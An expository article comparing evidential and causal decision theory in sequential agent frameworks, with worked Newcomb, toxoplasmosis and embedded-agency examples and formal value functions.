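# Stating and comparing decision theories in general sequential agent frameworks

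## Agents, histories and the one-shot decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. For each available act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability if it performs the act, and adds up the results. It then takes the act with the highest total.

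The main difficulty is how to interpret "if it performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying raises her chance of passing, so the probabilities have to depend on the act. But an act can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is a sign of. Philosophers have debated the two theories for more than fifty years, mostly using short thought experiments about boxes and predictors.

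A sequential agent framework makes this dispute computable. It describes an agent that alternates between acting and receiving information, and a probability distribution over everything that may happen to it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses such a framework to write the rival theories as formulas over one shared model. If two theories use the same model and the same utilities and still choose differently, the difference must come from an identifiable term in the formulas. For a single choice, that term is the probability of a fact that the agent cannot see. Chains of choices raise further questions but use the same vocabulary, so this section defines it in full before turning to the single choice.

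### Actions, percepts and policies

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which is whatever the environment returns, such as a camera image, a sum of money or a blank screen. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and each percept has a utility u(e_t). The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on.

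A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that may never occur. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so the agent never chooses actions at random.

An agent that adds up utilities forever may have to compare infinite sums. The usual solution is discounting, which gives later utilities less weight. Everitt and colleagues instead fix a finite lifetime m, so the agent cares only about the total utility of the percepts e1 to e_m. A fixed lifetime also removes one cause of time inconsistency, which occurs when an agent reaches the later steps of its plan and no longer prefers them. This can happen to an agent that always looks ten steps ahead, because after one step it takes an eleventh into account, which may change the plan it prefers.

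The value function ties these pieces together. For a given policy and a given history, it returns the total utility that the agent should expect from then on. Write h for the history so far, a for the action the policy now takes, and p(e) for the probability that percept e comes next, leaving open for the moment how to compute p. Then

V(h a) = Σ_e p(e) · ( u(e) + V(h a e) )

where V(h a e) is the value of carrying on with the policy from the longer history, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. In words: average, over the possible next percepts, the utility of the percept plus the value of what follows it.

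A two-step example shows how the recursion works. Someone about to leave the house can check the weather forecast or skip it, then carry an umbrella or leave it at home. Checking reduces utility by 1 and returns the percept "rain" or "dry"; skipping doesn't affect utility and returns a blank. Carrying the umbrella reduces utility by 3 in any weather. Leaving it at home reduces utility by 10 if it rains and by nothing if it stays dry. The chance of rain is 0.4, and the forecast is always right.

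If we count only the histories that a policy can reach, there are six policies. Four start with checking, since there are two forecasts and two responses to each, and two start with skipping. We evaluate the last actions first. After the percept "rain", carrying is worth −3 and leaving −10, so carrying is best. After "dry", leaving the umbrella is best and is worth 0. Checking first and then choosing well is therefore worth −1 + 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.2. After skipping, carrying is worth −3 and leaving is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4. So the best policy is to check and to carry the umbrella only if the forecast is rain. This policy is also time-consistent, because its action at each later history is the best one when evaluated from there.

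Evidential and causal theorists agree in this case. Whether it will rain doesn't influence whether this person checks the forecast, so checking is not evidence about the weather, and both use the same p(e). They disagree only when some hidden fact influences both what the agent does and what it receives.

### The one-shot model and the do-operator

The smallest model in which this can happen has a lifetime of one step and three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. The hidden state is a fact that the agent cannot observe when it decides, such as the contents of a closed box. Everitt and colleagues write the joint distribution as

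P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s) is the agent's prior belief about the hidden state, and P(e | s, a) is the probability of each percept given the state and the action. The middle factor, P(a | s), is unusual because it is the probability of the agent's own action given the hidden state. An agent with such a model treats itself as part of the world and its behaviour as having causes.

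Any distribution over three variables factors in this way, so the equation adds an assumption only when we read it as a causal graph. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. Here arrows run from the hidden state s to the action a and the percept e, and from a to e. We therefore assume that the hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and that the action influences the percept but not the hidden state.

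With a graph in hand, one can distinguish seeing an action from setting it. The tool for this is the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out what happens under do(a), an intervention that sets the action from outside, take the product above, delete the factor for the action, and insert the chosen action wherever it appears in the remaining factors:

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

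Deleting P(a | s) amounts to rubbing out the arrow from s to a. If something outside the system has set the action, then the action no longer tells us anything about its usual causes. Adding up over the hidden states gives the probability of each percept:

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Ordinary conditioning keeps the factor P(a | s) and divides by the overall probability of the action. The result has the same form, except that the agent's belief about the hidden state now takes the action into account:

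P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a), with P(s | a) = P(a | s) · P(s) / P(a)

Because the formula divides by P(a), an agent that gives an action probability zero cannot condition on that action, and so cannot evaluate it evidentially. The model must therefore assign every action a positive probability.

The do-operator makes sense only if the arrows are causal. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice. A network with an arrow from the decision to the prediction, drawn only to record that the two are correlated, is good enough for conditioning. But applying the do-operator to it would imply that the choice can change a prediction that has already been made. A causal network needs a further variable, the agent's predisposition,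 with arrows to both the decision and the prediction.

The two operations also require different data. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, one can estimate the conditional probability by watching similar agents face the same decision. To estimate the interventional probability, an experimenter would have to assign actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

### Three rules for a single choice

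The oldest of the three rules needs no graph. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the modeller supplies, for each action a, a distribution P_a over percepts, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ_e P_a(e) · u(e)

When the agent stands apart from its environment, as a chess program does, it is usually obvious what P_a should be. When a hidden state influences the action, it is not. The evidential rule puts the conditional probability in the empty place, and the causal rule puts the interventional probability there:

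Evidential value of a = Σ_e P(e | a) · u(e)

Causal value of a = Σ_e P(e | do(a)) · u(e)

Either theory thus becomes an instance of Savage's once we specify where P_a comes from. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a problem in Savage's form is incomplete until it specifies whether the agent should act evidentially, causally or in some other way.

Now put the two expansions over the hidden state side by side. The factor P(e | s, a) appears in both, and so does the utility. What differs is the weight on each hidden state: P(s | a) in the evidential formula, P(s) in the causal one. If we write U(s, a) for the expected utility of action a when the hidden state is s, subtraction gives

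evidential value − causal value = Σ_s ( P(s | a) − P(s) ) · U(s, a)

So the disagreement about a single choice is about whether the agent should revise its belief about the hidden state given the action it is considering. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) equals P(s) whenever the action is equally likely in every hidden state, and then the two values are the same. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, draws the same contrast from philosophy, using a table of two acts and two states. He adds that the two camps need not disagree about the facts, since a causal theorist can accept that the act is evidence about the state and still hold that this evidence should not affect how the act is judged.

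### Where the rules come from

Evidential decision theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. Savage had distinguished acts from states and assigned probabilities only to states. Jeffrey treated both as propositions, so acts also have probabilities and can count as evidence about states.

Causal decision theory began as a response to Newcomb's problem. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this act, that state would obtain." Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed and published this proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in reaching the agent's goals.

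Brian Skyrms, and David Lewis in *Causal decision theory* (1981), built causality into the states instead of using probabilities of conditionals. For Skyrms, a state is a full description of the relevant factors that the agent cannot influence. For Lewis, it is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Both average over the states using their unconditional probabilities. James Joyce gave a more general version in 1999. His later summary, in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), is that agents should choose what causally promotes good outcomes, even when the choice indicates bad outcomes that it does not cause.

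Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that these versions assign the same values under certain assumptions, chiefly that there is a definite fact about what would follow from each option, or at least about how likely each result would be. The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues is Skyrms's formula in Pearl's notation, with the hidden state s standing for the factors beyond the agent's influence and the percept e for what the agent can still affect.

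### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

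In the formal version, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box, full or empty, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. The predictor errs 1% of the time. The model expresses this through the agent's own behaviour: the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 if the box is full and with probability 0.01 if it is empty. Bayes' rule then gives

P(full | one-box) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

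and, in the same way, P(full | two-box) = 0.01. The evidential values follow:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The causal values use the prior of 0.5 for both actions:

- one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two. Leike and Everitt published a notebook of Python code for the paper's examples, and it returns exactly these four numbers. (The appendix to the paper gives 500,500 for the causal value of two-boxing, which is a misprint.)

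On the causal calculation, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever prior the agent has for a full box, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't matter. The evidential verdict does depend on accuracy, but a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to favor one-boxing. With an even prior, one-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as the error rate is below 49.95%. This is why Everitt and colleagues think such problems are fairly common. Employers guess at the honesty of their employees and parents at the intentions of their children, and they do somewhat better than chance. Somebody who can read an AI system's source code may do much better.

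The evidential verdict also depends on the prior, because an agent that is almost certain what is in the box learns almost nothing from its own choice. With a 1% error rate, the evidential agent switches to two-boxing once its prior for a full box exceeds roughly 0.99999.

For simplicity, the graph draws an arrow from the box to the action, although the content of a closed box does not cause anybody's choice. MacDermott and colleagues instead attribute the link to a common cause, the agent's predisposition. Both graphs give the same probabilities here. An intervention on the action cuts every arrow into it, whether the arrow starts at the box or at a predisposition, and leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5. Conditioning on the action captures the correlation whatever its source.

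The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand. If the agent's only goal is money, and rationality means pursuing one's goals in light of one's beliefs, it is hard to see why two-boxing would be rational.

Two-boxers reply that the money is either already in the box or not. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes the point with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so it can follow her advice without hearing it. To explain why one-boxers are richer, the chapter compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy but did not become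 rich by buying their tickets. Most one-boxers got to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had to choose between nothing and $1,000. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards people for being irrational, which does not make their choice rational.

Neither argument is generally accepted. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half favoured neither.

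### The toxoplasmosis problem

Everitt and colleagues pair Newcomb's problem with a second case because Newcomb's problem alone tends to make evidential theory look more profitable than causal theory. The second case is set in an imaginary world where a parasite makes its hosts unwell and attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant, and infected people are more likely to do it. Older versions use a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Everitt and colleagues avoid that version because smoking really does cause lung cancer, which makes the example confusing.

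The hidden state is infected or healthy, again with probability 0.5 each. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and infection subtracts 10, so the four outcomes have utilities −9 (infected, petting), −10 (infected, not petting), 1 (healthy, petting) and 0 (healthy, not petting).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting. The evidential value is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for petting and 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 for not petting, so the evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent uses the prior of 0.5 for both actions. The causal value is then −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so the causal agent pets the kitten.

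| Problem | Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb | Two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Pet | −7 | −4 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Do not pet | −2 | −5 |

Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem have the same formal structure. In each, the agent can take a small bonus whatever the hidden state (the transparent box, the pleasure of petting), while a large stake depends only on the hidden state (the million, the illness). The causal agent always takes the bonus. The evidential agent gives it up when doing so raises the probability of the good state by more than the ratio of bonus to stake. That ratio is 0.001 in Newcomb's problem and 0.1 in the toxoplasmosis problem. The differences in probability are 0.98 and 0.6, well above these ratios, so the evidential agent gives up the bonus in both problems.

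Yet people often react to them differently. Refusing to pet a kitten in order to avoid bad news about one's health seems pointless even to some people who would give up the $1,000. Evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence. The parasite presumably works by making its host want to pet cats, and the host can feel that urge. Once the agent has noticed whether it has the urge, petting the kitten gives it no further evidence about infection.

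The model can express this defence with one more variable. Let t be the urge, and let the hidden state influence the action only through t. Then P(s | a, t) = P(s | t), so once the agent knows t, the action gives no further evidence about s. The probability of infection given the urge is therefore the same for both actions, petting has the higher value by exactly 1, and the evidential agent pets the kitten, as the causal agent does. The defence claims that a realistic agent observes something, here the urge, that stops its action from being evidence about the hidden state. This changes what the model includes but not the formula for evidential value.

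The scope of the claim is less clear. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a suitable tickle in its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. If so, evidential agents would also two-box in Newcomb's problem, which some defenders of evidential decision theory do not want. Skyrms showed that the account of deliberation behind this argument does not reliably make evidential and causal decision theory agree. In Huttegger's alternative account, the two theories conflict only when the decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. These arguments do not help the agent in the toxoplasmosis problem of Everitt and colleagues, because it receives no percept before it acts and so has no urge it could take into account. The link from parasite to action therefore remains, and the two theories still disagree.

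## What the environment is allowed to know about the agent

The tickle defence works by adding a variable to the model. Modellers make choices of this kind before applying any decision theory, and the most basic is which facts about the agent the percepts may depend on. Percepts may depend on the agent's actions alone, on a hidden state that also influences its actions, on its whole policy, or on the program that produces its behaviour. Each option defines a class of environments with its own formal type, or list of inputs. A modeller who picks too narrow a class can usually still write down a problem, but it will be a different problem from the intended one, and often one with a particular theory's answer built in.

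### Dualistic environments

A dualistic environment receives the agent's actions and returns percepts. Nothing else about the agent makes a difference to it. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, picture the deterministic case as a tree with actions on the edges and percepts on the nodes: the agent chooses an edge and receives the percept at the far end. For environments that involve chance, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write

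ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t)

for the probability of the percepts e_1 to e_t when the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_t. The double bar distinguishes this from a conditional probability. The actions on its right are inputs, like numbers typed into a calculator, and the environment assigns them no probability of their own. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

Chess, go and video games fit this type. Chess would no longer fit if the opponent had used a copy of the chess program to prepare against it. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with a universal prior, is also dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

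The dualistic type cannot represent the feature of Newcomb's problem that is in dispute, a box whose content is already settled and yet correlates with the choice. One can still write a dualistic environment in which one-boxing pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note that the version with a predictor of fixed accuracy reduces in this way to an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. But this environment uses the evidential probabilities P(e | a). A modeller who entered P(e | do(a)) instead would get an environment in which two-boxing wins.

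### Hidden-state models

Everitt and colleagues make a place for it by extending their one-shot model over time. Write h_i for the history before step i, that is, a_1 e_1 … a_{i−1} e_{i−1}. Their environment model μ gives a hidden state s and a history of t steps the probability

μ(s, a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = μ(s) · Π_{i=1…t} μ(a_i | s, h_i) · μ(e_i | s, h_i a_i)

The hidden state s has prior probability μ(s) and does not change. Each step contributes two factors: the probability that the agent takes action a_i, given s and the history so far, and the probability of percept e_i after that action. If the action probabilities do not depend on s, the agent's actions provide no evidence about s, and the model is effectively dualistic.

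In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is full with probability 0.5, and the agent looks with probability 0.5 whatever the box contains. Looking reveals the content. If the agent sees a full box, it takes both boxes with probability 0.01, which yields $1,001,000. The probability that the state is "full" and the agent looks, sees a full box, takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0025.

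### What the factorization assumes

As in the one-shot model, the formula adds an assumption only when we read it as a causal graph. Here we assume that causality follows time, so the hidden state, the actions and the percepts influence only what comes later. Without this assumption, do(a) has either no meaning or the wrong one, as it would if the graph had an arrow from the choice to the prediction. The graph also has no arrow from the agent's policy to the percepts, so the policy can affect what happens only through the actions the agent actually takes.

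A second assumption is that every action has positive probability in every hidden state and after every history possible in that state. The evidential rule divides P(e, a) by P(a). If P(a) is zero, so is P(e, a), and the quotient is undefined, so the model does not determine what follows the action. An agent that has ruled out an action therefore has no value for it to compare with that of its preferred action, and cannot discover that ruling it out was a mistake.

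Every action must have positive probability given what the agent has already observed, not only overall. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, so that the agent one-boxes with probability 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Both actions still have an overall probability of 0.5, so the agent can evaluate both in the one-shot problem. But if the agent first looks and sees a full box, two-boxing has probability zero, and the agent can no longer evaluate it, although it pays $1,001,000. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues always give their predictors an error rate above zero. The causal rule also needs this condition. It doesn't divide by the probability of the next action, but one step later that action is part of the history, and the agent has to condition on it to update its belief about the hidden state.

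Conditioning on an action is well defined if the action has positive probability, but the result may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that is confident it always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it expects such damage to cause many other problems. Conditional on going right, it therefore expects a terrible outcome, so it goes left regardless of what is at the end of the right path.

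The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each action at random and observes the result. This often works, but a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a standing disposition to steal. Exploration would therefore lead the applicant to overestimate the value of stealing.

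Policies are deterministic in this framework, even though the model μ gives every action some probability. The two are compatible because the policy specifies what the agent will do, while μ represents the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour. Because policies are deterministic, the modeller can condition on the histories that agree with a given policy. A policy that gave every action some chance would agree with every history, so conditioning on agreement would provide no evidence.

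The drawback is that the framework excludes agents that benefit from randomizing. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and draw Death's location independently from the same probabilities as the agent's choice. An agent that stays with probability p then has an expected reward of 20 · p · (1 − p), which is 5 for a fair coin and 0 for either deterministic policy.

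The fixed lifetime keeps total utility finite and also prevents another division by zero. Suppose a theory conditions on all the agent's planned actions, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The probability that 100 actions in a row go to plan is then about 0.00003. For an endless plan the probability is zero, so conditioning on the plan would require dividing by zero.

The remaining structural assumption, that the set of actions is the same at every step, is mostly a notational convenience. In the problem with looking, one label stands for looking at the first step and for one-boxing at the second. Where the agent has nothing to decide, the modeller inserts a filler action, which has no consequences but still needs a probability. Without this assumption, the modeller would have to list the available actions for each history, but the rest of the framework would still work.

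Finally, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model, μ, is accurate in the ways that matter for the decision. The agent's real actions do not come from this model. The true environment contains the agent and may alter its algorithm, so the agent may not even do what it planned. Without the assumption, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the decision rule or from a poor model. But the assumption is questionable. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem always takes both boxes, yet its model gives one-boxing an overall probability of 0.5, and the formulas do not correct this.

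### Policy-dependent environments

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 if and only if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. A reliable predictor will fill the box for an agent that takes one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't, so this agent gets $1,000,000. In the hidden-state model with looking, all three sequential theories that Everitt and colleagues define assign a value of $500,500 to the policy of looking and then choosing this way. This is because the prior for a full box is 0.5, and the model connects the content only with the action the agent goes on to take. It cannot connect an empty box with what the agent would have done if the box were full. Letting the hidden state record the agent's disposition helps only in part, because an action is evidence about a disposition only in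 histories where the agent takes it.

A policy-dependent environment solves this by taking the policy itself as an input. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment as a function

μ(π, h) = next percept

where π is the agent's policy and h is the history. The environment may thus run the policy on any history it likes. Bell and colleagues do the same for Markov decision processes, with rewards and transitions that depend on the state, the action and the policy. They specify what follows an action even when the policy gives it probability zero. The policy is an input here and not an event with a probability, so the 0/0 problem does not arise.

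Alexander and colleagues prove that this type is richer than the dualistic one. One of their environments starts by simulating the agent on a history in which it has just taken action b. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent would respond with action a and 0 otherwise, and gives no reward after that. An agent that always takes a scores 1, while an agent that takes a everywhere except in that history, where it takes b, scores 0. The two agents behave identically, because neither takes b at the start and so the history never occurs. No dualistic environment can distinguish them, and neither can the sequential theories in a hidden-state model, since their value functions depend only on histories that the policy can reach.

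In a less artificial example from the same work, a button appears in a quarter of rounds. The agent gets 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In rounds without a button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gets 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing yields an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round and never pushing yields 0.5, even though pushing is better whenever there is a button.

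Counterfactual mugging has the same feature. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks the agent for $100, and on heads she pays it $10,000 if and only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The request and the prize never occur in the same history, so the agent's payment never precedes the prize it would earn. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. With a low card she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To do better on average, she has to hide a low card and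 lose 25 cents, because doing so reduces her loss in the case where she draws a high one.

Bell and colleagues give a milder, everyday example, self-driving cars that drive carefully. If an experimenter picks careful or aggressive driving at random each morning, they will find that careful driving prevents accidents, because other drivers don't know the day's setting. But once the cars are common and everyone knows they are timid, people cut them off. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add that markets, institutions and users of recommendation systems also form expectations about an agent and act on them. They point out that reinforcement learning still usually assumes a fixed environment, which leaves out such reactions. How an agent should learn and plan when these reactions matter is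 a separate question.

However, hidden-state models are not simply a special case of policy-dependent environments, which describe how a policy affects the world but have no factor for what influences the policy. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the parasite influences the agent, so a modeller using a policy-dependent environment must first decide whether a policy of petting goes with a higher risk of infection, which is the question on which evidential and causal agents disagree.

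### Environments that contain the agent's program

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's own source code, so that it defects exactly when the agent does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out this link between the two players' actions because it is logical, not causal. A hidden state could represent the opponent's move, but every action must have positive probability in every hidden state, so the opponent's move is no longer guaranteed to match the agent's.

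A policy-dependent environment can represent an opponent that is an exact copy of the agent, since it only has to run the agent's policy π a second time. It cannot represent an opponent that responds to the agent's code itself. Alexander and colleagues require a computable extended environment to return the same percept for any two programs that compute the same policy. An opponent that cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own violates this requirement. To include such an opponent, the environment must take the agent's program as input instead of its policy.

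Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and remove the input altogether. They proceed in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment, which can rewrite both. The agent proposes its next program, the environment decides what the next program actually is, and an outside machine of unlimited power runs it. A "space-time-embedded" agent loses the outside machine as well, and the environment carries out the agent's computation like any other process. If c_t stands for the bits that make up the agent at time t, its value is

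V(c_1 … c_{t−1}) = Σ_{c_t} ρ(c_t | c_1 … c_{t−1}) · ( γ_t · u(c_1 … c_t) + V(c_1 … c_t) )

where ρ is a probability distribution over how the world develops and γ_t is the weight of utility at time t. This resembles the value function for actions and percepts, but it contains neither. The only thing left to maximize over is c_1, the initial program, subject to a limit on its length. Orseau and Ring infer that genuine choice lies only with whoever writes that program.

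One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Other patterns may drift in and destroy it, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. After the first few steps there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

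### The embedded-agency objection

Some critics consider only this last class realistic. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau observes that any program we run on a computer is part of the world, and that the world computes it. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares writes that such an agent has to infer a universe that computes it and achieve goals there.

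Demski and Garrabrant use this to object to how decision problems are normally set up. To maximize, an agent needs a function from actions to outcomes. The dualistic and policy-dependent types supply one by treating the agent as a part that can be swapped while the rest of the world stays the same. Hidden-state models supply one by giving the action a separate factor that an intervention can delete. But when an agent is inside its environment, its action is a fact about that environment. If the agent knows its own code well enough to predict its action, the other actions have probability zero, and conditioning on them is undefined.

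Replacing probability with logic does not help, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it chooses. It knows its own code and the code of its small universe, and it searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

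Suppose the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half is then true, and so is the second, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true in logic. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the $5.

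Someone looking at this problem from outside can easily see that $10 is better. According to Demski and Garrabrant, that is because whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, which is most of the work of solving it. They similarly object that Orseau and Ring's definition relies on a designer who surveys reality from outside and picks the best program to insert. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's model is a useful theory of intelligence because its assumptions are too weak. Orseau and Ring concede that it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit. This is a serious drawback for comparing decision theories, because a formula without actions cannot include either P(e | a) or P(e | do(a)).

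A simpler class suffices whenever the environment has no access to the agent's workings. A chess program runs on hardware in the same world as its opponent, but if the opponent responds only to moves, the model can leave out the hardware without losing anything. Bell and colleagues think that most real problems are only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts to the car's actions and not to its policy. Even access to source code need not require the richest class, because extracting exact action probabilities from code may be infeasible, and a predictor who just runs the code many times learns only about the policy.

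This reply answers the objection when the modeller can specify what information about the agent reaches the environment, and how. It does not cover an agent whose memory or code others can alter. Orseau and Ring warn that such an agent may take large risks if it cannot represent that possibility. The reply also does not tell an agent that can predict its own choice how to evaluate the alternatives. It does cover most of the standard test problems, and the table lists the classes that can express each of them.

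| Problem | Dualistic | Hidden-state | Policy-dependent | Contains the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb | Only with one theory's answer built in | Yes, if the predictor can err | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb with a transparent box | No | No, links the content only to the action taken | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No, the payment never precedes the prize | Yes | Yes |
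| Prisoner's dilemma against one's own source code | No | Only with an unreliable copy | Yes, if the opponent merely runs the code | Yes |

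## Evidential decision theory over a sequence of actions

In a one-shot problem, evidential decision theory conditions on the action under consideration. An agent facing several choices also has a plan for the later ones, and the one-shot rule doesn't specify whether to condition on that plan too. Suppose someone must decide today whether to see a doctor, and knows that if they met a kitten tomorrow they would not pet it. If refusing to pet kittens is a sign of health, they could treat their plan to refuse as evidence of health today, or wait until they have actually refused.

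Everitt and colleagues define a theory for each option. In sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent treats its next action as evidence, while in sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it treats all its planned future actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". Past actions count as evidence in both theories because they are part of the history.

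### Two value functions

Write h_t for the history before step t, π for the policy and m for the lifetime. The action-evidential value of taking action a_t and then following π is

V_act(h_t a_t) = Σ_{e_t} μ(e_t | h_t a_t) · ( u(e_t) + V_act(h_t a_t e_t) )

This is the ordinary recursive value function, with the evidential conditional probability used as the probability of the next percept. The value of a history that ends in a percept is the value of the action that π prescribes there.

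To condition on a plan, one needs an event that represents it. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and the outcomes here are whole histories. Everitt and colleagues use the event that the history is consistent with the policy from step t to step m:

Π_{t:m} = { a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … : a_i = π(h_i) for every i from t to m }

The policy-evidential value adds this event to the condition, starting from the step after the current one:

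V_pol(h_t a_t) = Σ_{e_t} μ(e_t | h_t a_t, Π_{t+1:m}) · ( u(e_t) + V_pol(h_t a_t e_t) )

The agent thus predicts its next percept partly from what it will do after receiving that percept. Probability theory allows this, since one can condition on later events as well as earlier ones.

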